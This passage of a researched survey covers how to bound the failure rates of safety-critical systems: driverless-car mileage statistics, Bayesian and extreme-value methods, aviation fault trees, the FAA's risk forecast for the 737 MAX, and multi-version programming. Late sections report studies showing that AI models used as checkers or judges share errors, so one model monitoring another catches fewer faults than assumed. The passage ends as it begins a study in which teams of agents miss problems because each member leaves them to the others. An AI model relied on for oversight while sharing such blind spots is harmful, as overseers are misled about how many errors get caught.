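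Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They showed that if an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing, then

Chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a one in a thousand chance of running another million. An observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to be even 50 per cent confident that the next billion will also be free of failure.

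They also explained that debugging brings diminishing returns because testers find the faults that show up often early, and the remaining ones show up rarely. In one military control system, testers had to run the program nearly 12 times as long to raise the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A good development record gives only limited assurance. If a company has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one fails is still one in 12.

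The aviation target is so strict that even a fleet's complete service history could not confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, or roughly 100 million flight hours. If the fleet retired without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be three per 100 million hours, 30 times the target.

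Tests alone cannot show how safe such systems are, but this does not mean the systems are unsafe. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic argument but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. They noted that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt is then whether the test set-up is right. They also objected to people citing their work as a reason to certify systems without any probabilistic argument. They thought regulators and the public should know when the evidence supports only limited confidence.

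### Starting from prior confidence

The calculations so far use no information about a car except its mileage. Engineers usually know much more, such as how it performed in simulation and whether its emergency systems passed formal checks. A Bayesian analyst expresses that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then updates those probabilities with the driving record.

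The difficulty is choosing the prior. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. The choice would hardly matter if there were many failures to learn from, but it can determine the answer when there are few or none. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid having to specify a full prior. The assessor states only a few things that the evidence can support, and the method finds the prior consistent with those statements that gives the least favourable conclusion.

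In their main example, the assessor has to supply two statements:

- the probability, before road testing, that the car meets a demanding engineering goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers;
- a rate below which no car could go, because a tyre or another part can always fail.

If no deaths occur, the worst case is easy to describe. Either the car only just meets its goal, or its rate is only just unacceptable, which makes it the kind of bad car most likely to get through the test. Applying their theorem to the RAND benchmark, with a goal 100 times safer, gives these distances for 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as people:

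| Confidence before testing that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 477 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

The last row shows how strongly the prior can affect the result, since an assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs no road test. A single death can also greatly increase the distance needed. Suppose the assessor starts at 90 per cent and takes one death per million billion miles as the lowest possible rate, a value that Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration. After one death, the distance needed rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. This is because, in the worst case, the assessor's confidence rests on the car being so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence against that belief.

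Whether this answers the 1993 arguments depends on where the initial confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This works best for a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. It works less well for a large learned model with few predecessors. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough "are so often wrong". A researcher on the Bayesian study concedes, in a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how confident one was before it.

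The driving record also has to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records a failure but not which kind, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the data conservatively.

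Conservative Bayesian inference improves on ignoring what engineers know, and for targets close to human performance it can reduce the mileage needed to a practical level. But for a target of one failure in a billion hours, nearly all the confidence would still have to come from the prior.

### Extrapolating from near misses and injuries

Researchers can also work around the shortage of deaths by studying injuries, which are more common. In the 2013 figures, there were about 71 reported injuries for every death. If automated cars had the same ratio, researchers could estimate their death rate by measuring their injury rate and dividing by 71.

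Waymo's injury crashes are 82 per cent below the human benchmark. If its fatal involvements were lower by the same proportion, the expected number over 271.3 million miles would be about one, compared with six at the human rate. Its crashes with serious injury or death are 90 to 95 per cent below the benchmark, depending on the count, which would imply between 0.3 and 0.6 fatal involvements. The actual number was two, which fits the first estimate well and the second less well, but two events are too few to show which ratio is right.

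The human ratio may well not apply to driverless cars. A careful driverless car may avoid nearly all the crashes that it could cause, leaving those in which somebody else drives into it at high speed. Such crashes could be a small share of human drivers' injury crashes but a large share of the remaining deaths. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries partly to avoid a related error. Counting only serious injuries would make a technology look safe if it caused few of them but many deaths.

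Minor events are a poor guide to fatal ones when the two have different causes. In NHTSA's review of Autopilot, none of the 145 crashes after a loss of grip was fatal, but 13 of the frontal crashes were. An update that prevented every loss of grip would have saved none of those lives, but a company that tracked only its total number of crashes would have seen a large improvement.

Takeovers by safety drivers are an even weaker guide. Pan and colleagues point out that drivers take over only when they notice a problem, so the count misses hazards they overlooked. The count may also fall because drivers have come to trust the car. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning tests but not for supporting safety claims.

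Extreme value theory offers a more formal way to extrapolate. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In road safety, the analyst measures how close each near miss came to a crash, for example by the time left before impact. Beyond a suitable threshold, many kinds of data follow a common pattern:

Chance of going at least x beyond the threshold = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

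Here σ describes the typical size of an excess, and ξ describes how quickly the extremes die away. (When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).) Suppose that a fleet logs every occasion on which a car comes within 1.5 seconds of a collision. A crash is then an excess of 1.5 seconds. If σ is 0.3 seconds, the forecast depends on ξ as follows:

| Value of ξ | Crashes expected per 1,000 close calls |
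|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |

With 100 close calls, an estimate of ξ is typically uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the data might not be enough to tell any of these rows apart. With 1,000, the uncertainty shrinks to about 0.06, and the forecast becomes useful. The forecast is still a number of crashes, so the analyst needs impact speeds and other data to estimate how many would kill someone.

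The theory also assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. That is reasonable for a car that follows others too closely, since a slightly shorter gap makes a crash slightly more likely. But Littlewood and Strigini observed that software failures tend to come from particular combinations of events, not from too much of some measurable stress. The Qantas A330 pitched down because of the exact timing of two false readings, and investigators knew of no milder cases to extrapolate from. Similarly, a car whose software does not recognise a crossing truck may show no sign of trouble until a truck crosses its path.

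### Failures that come in clusters

Failures often cluster because a common cause, such as a storm or a faulty software release, affects many vehicles at once. The counts then vary more than the Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion.

Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions on which test cars in California left automated mode between December 2017 and November 2019. For some companies, they found more variation than a Poisson model predicts. The ratio of actual to predicted variation should be about 1 under that model. It was close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month, which looked like a real but weak improvement under the Poisson model. After allowing for the extra variation, they could no longer distinguish this trend from no change. They could still detect the declines at Cruise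 and Pony AI.

A record without deaths is also weaker evidence of safety if deaths come in clusters. Suppose fatal crashes come in groups of five, each caused by a bad software release. The limit of 3/m then applies to the rate of groups, and the limit for crashes is five times as high. For a fleet that had driven Waymo's distance without a fatal crash, the limit would rise from 1.1 to 5.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The analyst cannot learn the size of the groups from a record that contains none, and so has to judge how many vehicles one fault could affect.

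### Software updates and new cities

Waymo's mileage total combines miles from many software releases. If a new release had driven 20 million miles without a death, counting only those miles would give an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, which is far too high to be reassuring. Counting all the miles gives a much lower limit but assumes that the new release is no worse than the old ones. Pan and colleagues take the strict view that evidence may no longer be valid when the system changes, and that engineers must retest whatever the change affects.

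Most updates are meant to improve safety, but some introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini stressed that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. But discarding all earlier evidence after each small change would be wasteful. Zhao and colleagues extend their method so that an assessor can state what is known about failure rates before and after a change, and carry over only as much confidence as that knowledge supports. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that an update did no harm can rely on the old record to that extent, but needs new miles of driving to address the remaining 10 per cent of doubt.

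They also consider the argument that the rate can be treated as constant because updates to the learned software may matter little if a simple, unchanging safety system catches most of its errors. But a new version makes different errors, which the safety system may not catch as well. Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the harm if the update is faulty. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical work by Bishop and colleagues on this kind of gradual release, in which a small fleet drives for a short period and its safe record supports a somewhat larger deployment.

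Moving to a new city raises much the same problem, because the software meets different roads, weather and drivers. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to measure how demanding an environment is for software, and so no way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Waymo's results give some reason to think that its injury rate in one city is a rough guide to its rate in another. Across five areas, its rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, less than a twofold difference, while its human benchmarks for those areas differ more than threefold.

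Rarer outcomes are harder to judge. Waymo's cars had covered 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, the area where they had driven least, without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and none about 15 per cent of the time. For deaths alone, the Atlanta miles give an upper limit of 35 per 100 million, so any confidence about deaths there has to come from data on the other cities. For driving on snow, which Waymo's data do not cover, m is close to zero, so 3/m sets no useful limit.

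## Engineering estimates of accident probability

Engineers have no practical test that can show a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, so they calculate its rate from the failure rates of parts, which are high enough to measure. They also have to make assumptions about how parts fail together and how people respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made such a calculation for the 737 MAX between its two crashes, and one of its assumptions was probably far too optimistic.

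### Severity classes and allowed probabilities

Aviation regulators pair the severity of each possible failure with the highest probability they will accept.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the crew | Can exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Noticeably smaller safety margins, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
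| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is. The FAA standardised the criteria for these assessments across aircraft systems in August 2024, according to GAMA, a trade body for aircraft manufacturers.

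The limit of one per billion flight hours comes from a rough calculation made decades ago. Airliners then had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, so the limit applies to each condition separately.

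The severity class can matter more than the failure rate. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which allowed one per 100,000 hours. Indonesian investigators roughly estimated one sensor failure per million hours. At that rate, the design was ten times better than its target. Had Boeing rated the failure as catastrophic, the same sensor would have missed the target by a factor of 1,000, and the design would have broken the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

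### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree starts with the accident and works down to the failures that could produce it. If any one of several failures is enough, an OR gate joins them, and their probabilities roughly add when they are small. If all of them must happen, an AND gate joins them, and their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

Suppose a driverless forklift will hit a worker if its brakes fail or if both of its obstacle sensors fail in the same hour. The brakes fail once in 10 million hours and each sensor once in 100,000. If the sensors fail independently, they fail together once in 10 billion hours, so the brakes account for nearly all the risk and improving the sensors would barely reduce it.

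Now suppose that 5 per cent of sensor failures have a cause that disables both, such as low sun or a bad software update. Engineers often write the share of such failures as β and the failure rate of one sensor as λ:

Joint failure rate ≈ βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²

The first term is 5 in 10 million and the second is less than 1 in 10 billion. The sensors now fail together about 5,000 times as often as before, and they are five times as dangerous as the brakes. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term.

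For two such sensors to fail together no more than once in a billion hours, fewer than about one in 11,000 sensor failures can have a shared cause. By the same zero-event rule that applies to deaths, showing this from experience would take some 33,000 sensor failures, none with a shared cause. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that means more than three billion hours of sensor use. The fault tree therefore still requires an impossible test, in this case to justify its assumption that the sensors fail independently.

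Failures that nobody notices also weaken a backup. If mechanics test a backup sensor only every 1,000 hours, a failed backup will have been dead for an average of 500 hours when they find it, and there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that the backup is already dead when the main sensor fails. The pair then fails about once in 20 million hours, even if the two sensors have no shared cause of failure.

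Some analysts add a second diagram that runs forwards, from an initial event to its possible outcomes. *Quantifying Risk in Commercial Aviation with Fault Trees and Event Sequence Diagrams* (Dillon-Merrill, Bier and colleagues, 2014) combines the two kinds of diagram. The FAA also used a method based on a forward chain for the MAX.

### How the FAA estimates risk in service

When a problem appears on airliners already in service, the FAA has to decide whether to require a repair and how long airlines may take over it. It once relied mainly on engineering judgement, according to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, a draft policy statement. Since 2011 it has used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. The basic formula is:

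Expected deaths = F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO

| Term | Meaning | Value for the MAX in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| F | How often the problem occurs per flight hour | Rate of false sensor readings that set off MCAS |
| U | Flight hours per aircraft per day | Average use |
| N | Number of aircraft | 4,800 |
| T | Time | About 30 years |
| CP | Chance that the problem leads to an accident | 1 in 100 |
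| FIR | Deaths per person on board | 1.05, which allows for people on the ground |
| EO | People on board | About 180 to 190, judging from the totals |

The first four terms give the number of times the problem will occur. The flaw in MCAS was present on every MAX all the time, so it had no frequency. For such cases, the draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* advises engineers to use the frequency of another event in the chain, which here would be the false sensor reading. If a problem has never occurred, they may estimate its rate by dividing 0.693 by the hours flown. At that rate, there would have been a 50 per cent chance of no occurrences in those hours. The estimate is less than a quarter of the 95 per cent upper limit.

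Under TARAM, the FAA uses the result to make two estimates. The first is the risk over the fleet's remaining life if nobody fixes the problem. One guideline for that risk is 0.02 "weighted events", meaning accidents multiplied by the share of people on board whom they kill. A higher figure requires at least an airworthiness directive, an order to airlines, according to The Columbian. The second estimate is the risk while the repair is under way. For larger airliners, the guideline for that period is three expected deaths, and engineers can calculate how many days the fleet may fly before reaching that number.

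The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes, explains that only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft and that no numerical threshold applies, so neither guideline determines the decision.

### The forecast for the 737 MAX

The FAA completed its assessment on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, according to FlightGlobal. It had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. The analysts assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope with an MCAS malfunction after this reminder. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reports that they expected those crews to react within ten seconds.

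The analysts forecast 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if the software was not fixed. This works out to about 190 deaths per crash because they assumed that everyone on board would die, along with five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. The forecast number of crashes was 770 times the guideline, so there was no doubt that MCAS needed changing. Boeing had reached a similar view on 15 November. Slides in a hearing record from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) show that its safety board judged the chance of losing an aircraft this way to be above one in a billion per flight.

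The FAA nevertheless let the MAX fly. On its form, in the same record, the FAA described the risk to the fleet before airlines had the new software as "sufficiently low". The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

A rough calculation shows how both conclusions could follow from one forecast. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years. In the winter of 2018 to 2019, the fleet averaged only about 330 aircraft. At the forecast rate of 2,921 deaths over 144,000 aircraft-years, a fleet of that size would reach three expected deaths in a little over five months. Most of the forecast deaths involved aircraft that Boeing had not yet built.

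### Bad luck, a wrong input or a wrong rule

The Ethiopian Airlines crash came 97 days after the FAA completed its forecast. Critics often describe the forecast as one crash every two or three years. If that rate were constant, the chance of a crash within 97 days would be about 8 to 12 per cent, so a crash that soon would be unlikely but not remarkable.

That calculation overstates the chance of a crash implied by the forecast, because it spreads the crashes evenly over decades in which the fleet was expected to grow more than tenfold. The aircraft flying in those 97 days made up only about 0.06 per cent of the fleet's expected lifetime use. Their share of the 15.4 forecast crashes is 0.009, which implies about a 1 per cent chance of a crash in that period. The chance might be 2 per cent if the analysts expected the aircraft to fly for fewer years, but bad luck would still be a poor explanation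 for the crash.

If one MCAS malfunction in 100 caused a crash, the forecast of 15.4 crashes also implies about 1,540 malfunctions, of which roughly one would fall in those 97 days, and one did. The FAA's estimate of the malfunction rate therefore fits what happened, but it was surprising that the crew did not recover.

| Share of crews who fail to cope | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash in the 97 days | Time to reach three expected deaths |
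|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 1 per cent | 5 months |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 9 per cent | 16 days |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 37 per cent | 3 days |

If half of crews failed, the crash was about 40 times as likely as it would have been if one in 100 failed. One crash cannot establish the true failure rate, but it is strong evidence against a rate of one in 100.

The FAA had some grounds for its optimism. A runaway stabiliser was a standard emergency, the crew of the flight from Denpasar had recovered without any briefing on MCAS, and later crews would have the reminder. But the FAA lacked important evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee's staff found at least six internal Boeing documents that mentioned the test, but Boeing could find no record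 of telling the FAA about it.

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had estimated such a number for a different TARAM analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a failure. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on one in 100 as a reasonable middle value. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

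The decision rule made the wrong input more dangerous because it used a single best estimate without accounting for how wrong that estimate might be. If the analysts had given an 80 per cent chance to a rate of one failure in 100 and a 20 per cent chance to one in two, the average would have been about 11 in 100, and the fleet would have reached three expected deaths in about two weeks. Even modest doubt about the crews would have been a reason to ground the aircraft or demand evidence from simulators quickly.

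In written answers published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the FAA told Congress that TARAM was not its only tool for making decisions, and pointed out that it had ordered the reminder and begun work on a redesign before the analysis was complete. This is a fair reply to the charge that it had accepted 15 crashes, but it does not explain why the FAA judged that the fleet could safely wait for the redesign. That judgment depended on the figure for crews. The FAA ran another TARAM analysis on 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, and grounded the MAX the next day.

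### What the National Academies recommended

The FAA refused to discuss its 2018 analysis of the MAX with the National Academies' committee, so the committee reviewed the method in general. It accepted the approach of tracing a chain of events and multiplying their probabilities. Most of its 13 recommendations concern the inputs to the analysis and how officials use the result.

Limited access to data was one weakness. Engineers depend on manufacturers and airlines for the data TARAM needs, but those companies have no explicit agreement to supply it. The FAA's main system for sharing safety data did not cover operations worldwide, which was a significant gap because both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines. Some data requests also took months. The committee wanted formal agreements on what data companies collect and how the FAA gets it.

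The National Academies found no apparent way in TARAM to assess how crews perform in the situation they actually face. They asked the FAA to measure the performance of flight, cabin and maintenance crews under a wide range of conditions. This would be slow and expensive, but it addresses crew performance, the input that failed in 2018. An average for all emergencies would not have been enough, because the MAX crews faced several misleading alarms at once.

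The committee also found that engineers relied on judgement to account for common-cause failures and had no guidance on how uncertainty should affect a decision. When they tested their assumptions, they usually changed one input at a time, which can miss the combined effect of several wrong inputs. The FAA had only one recognised TARAM expert at the time. The National Academies recommended measuring uncertainty where practical, considering numerical models of common-cause failure, and studying independent review of important analyses.

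The FAA published a draft revision of its handbook in March 2025 (MARPA, *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, 2025). In the draft, the FAA recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values for any input that rests on judgement, particularly judgement about human reliability. Doing this in 2018 would have exposed the problem if the high value had been high enough. But the FAA also tells engineers not to set every doubtful input to its worst value at once, and not to make deliberately cautious estimates, which could draw limited resources away from more serious problems. This advice is sensible for ranking hundreds of routine faults but less suitable for a new hazard that has just killed 189 people, where the most likely value can be well below the average of the plausible ones.

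### Looking for unsafe control instead of failures

Leveson, who treats accidents as failures of control, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that uses no probabilities. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram the system's human and automatic controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. Finally, they ask how each command, such as MCAS's only command, to push the nose down, could be unsafe.

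| How a command can be unsafe | Example for MCAS |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The wing is close to a stall and MCAS does nothing |
| The controller gives it when it is harmful | The angle of attack is normal but the sensor reads high |
| The timing or order is wrong | MCAS acts again just after the pilots have corrected its last command |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | MCAS moves the tail further than the pilots can counter with the column |

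Finally, the analysts look for ways each of these could happen, such as a bad sensor, a delay or a pilot who does not know that the function exists. They turn the results into design constraints. One constraint for MCAS would be that it must never move the tail further than the pilots can counter. The original design violated this constraint, which analysts can see without knowing how often sensors fail.

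The table is easy to fill in after two crashes, but analysts in 2012 might have missed some of the rows. Leveson and other supporters of STPA report that in side-by-side comparisons it revealed the same scenarios as fault trees, plus others, especially ones involving software and people. But supporters ran many of those comparisons, and identifying more scenarios does not by itself prevent more accidents.

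STPA does not estimate probabilities because many of its scenarios have no meaningful rate. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails per million hours, but a wrong requirement is wrong on every flight, and nobody knows how often designers misjudge what pilots will do. Leveson objects that any figure for such things will be a guess, and that multiplying it by measured rates makes it look like a measurement, as the figure of one crew in 100 illustrates.

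But some decisions need at least a rough number. With STPA, the FAA could have found in December 2018 how MCAS might cause another crash, but not whether five more months of flying was an acceptable risk. STPA also cannot show which of 200 scenarios to deal with first. The two approaches work better together, because STPA can find scenarios that a fault tree would omit, and engineers can then quantify the ones for which they have data. The National Academies made a similar suggestion about the FAA's own methods, saying that joining the fault trees from certification to TARAM's chains of events could reveal missing failure conditions.

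### Machine learning under current rules

A learned model with fixed weights fails because of the inputs it receives, not because it wears out or breaks as a sensor does. Its failure rate depends on how often it receives inputs that it handles badly, so an engineer cannot look the rate up in a parts catalogue.

Ordinary software has the same property, so aviation regulators don't assign software a failure probability. They assign it a level from A to E based on how much harm it could do, and the level determines how strictly the developers must work. At level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every decision in it. This shows that the developers worked carefully, but it doesn't establish how often the software will fail. The MCAS software did what Boeing specified, so more careful coding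 would not have prevented either crash.

Developers cannot trace each requirement to a specific part of a learned model, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed "learning assurance" in guidance published in 2024, under which developers must justify their training data, define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that it performs well on new data from those conditions. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with uses where a mistake would do less harm.

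Designers can also put a simpler, conventional monitor around the model and base the safety case on the monitor. If the model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the monitor must miss no more than one in a million of those errors to meet the target for catastrophic failures. The fog, glare or bad sensor data that causes the model's error must also not cause the monitor to miss it.

The main standards for cars divide hazards differently, by whether a fault causes them. ISO 26262 covers faults. For the most safety-critical functions, it sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Like the aviation rules, it sets requirements for how software is developed. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera cannot make out a pedestrian against the sun. Manufacturers have to search for such situations, choose a criterion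 for acceptable risk and provide evidence that the car meets it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before sale.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an overall criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a third of the US rate that RAND used as its benchmark. The criterion covers deaths from every kind of failure, including failures of a learned model, so a manufacturer does not need a separate rate for the model. A fleet would have to drive about 900 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence, from driving alone, that it meets the criterion.

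## Experiments and simulations

A backup, a monitor or a human supervisor is useful only if it works when the main system fails. Experimenters can check this by causing failures instead of waiting for them, and they can give many people or programs the same failure and compare the results. But they can test only failures that somebody has thought of, so experiments are better at finding weaknesses in a safeguard than at showing that it has none.

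### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A majority vote among separately written versions of a program is a good safeguard only if the versions rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested how often they fail together.

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

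The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). At least three failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one would be expected under the same assumption.

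About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several programmers remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching is a poor explanation, and some parts of the problem were probably easy to get wrong.

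Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the programs were small, that the students had not followed a proper development method, and that 200 tests were too few. They also said their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are different. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, run on 921,000 inputs, had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

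The reply is convincing on the narrow point that nobody should assume independence. The objection about size is stronger, and Knight and Leveson themselves warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Better working methods might also have helped, though Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from the faults that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce joint failures.

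Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Each of 23 models wrote a program in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 candidate programs passed the entry tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
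| Tests on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million tests, one version | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million tests, majority vote of three | About 40 | 131 |

The AI-written versions failed less often on average than the students' versions, but voting helped them less. It cut failures about seventeenfold for the students' versions and threefold for the AI-written ones. Of all the possible groups of three AI-written versions, 68 per cent never failed. The other groups failed on an average of 416 tests, close to the maximum of 419, so nearly all of them were failing on the same inputs. Voting removed the unusual mistakes, including those of one very poor version, but not the mistake that many versions shared.

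That mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a shared misunderstanding of geometry. A clearer specification might still have prevented it.

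### Different models, same errors

A hospital or car company might use one AI model to check another, but this helps only if the second model tends to be right when the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. In one set, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

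Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because a mistake in the answer key would make every good model "wrong" in the same way. Such mistakes are a less plausible explanation for forecasts of real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

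Adding more models brings less protection than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5 per cent, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that all of them fail at once. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair shares four of those errors. These figures would be the same whether all three models failed together on four questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems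 are too few to measure precisely how far the prediction fell short, but no system that picks one of the 67 models' answers could have got those problems right.

Choosing a checker from another company is the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models that judged whether fixed claims were true. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

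Chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two independent checkers that each accept 20 per cent of false claims would both accept 4 per cent of them. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activity and measured correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. At those correlations, both checkers would accept 9.8 per cent and 8.2 per cent of false claims, respectively. The measured rate of shared false acceptance was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With another way of reading the verdicts, the shared rate was slightly higher across families. A more accurate checker would usually help more than one that is only different.

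None of this work measured harm, and the tests consist of questions with known answers. Newer models will get more of these questions right, so they will share fewer errors even if their errors remain highly correlated.

### Teams of AI agents

A team of agents can also miss a problem that a single agent would have caught, because each member leaves it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. They had to build software that used synthetic patient records to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the instructions, treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below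 $1,000. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

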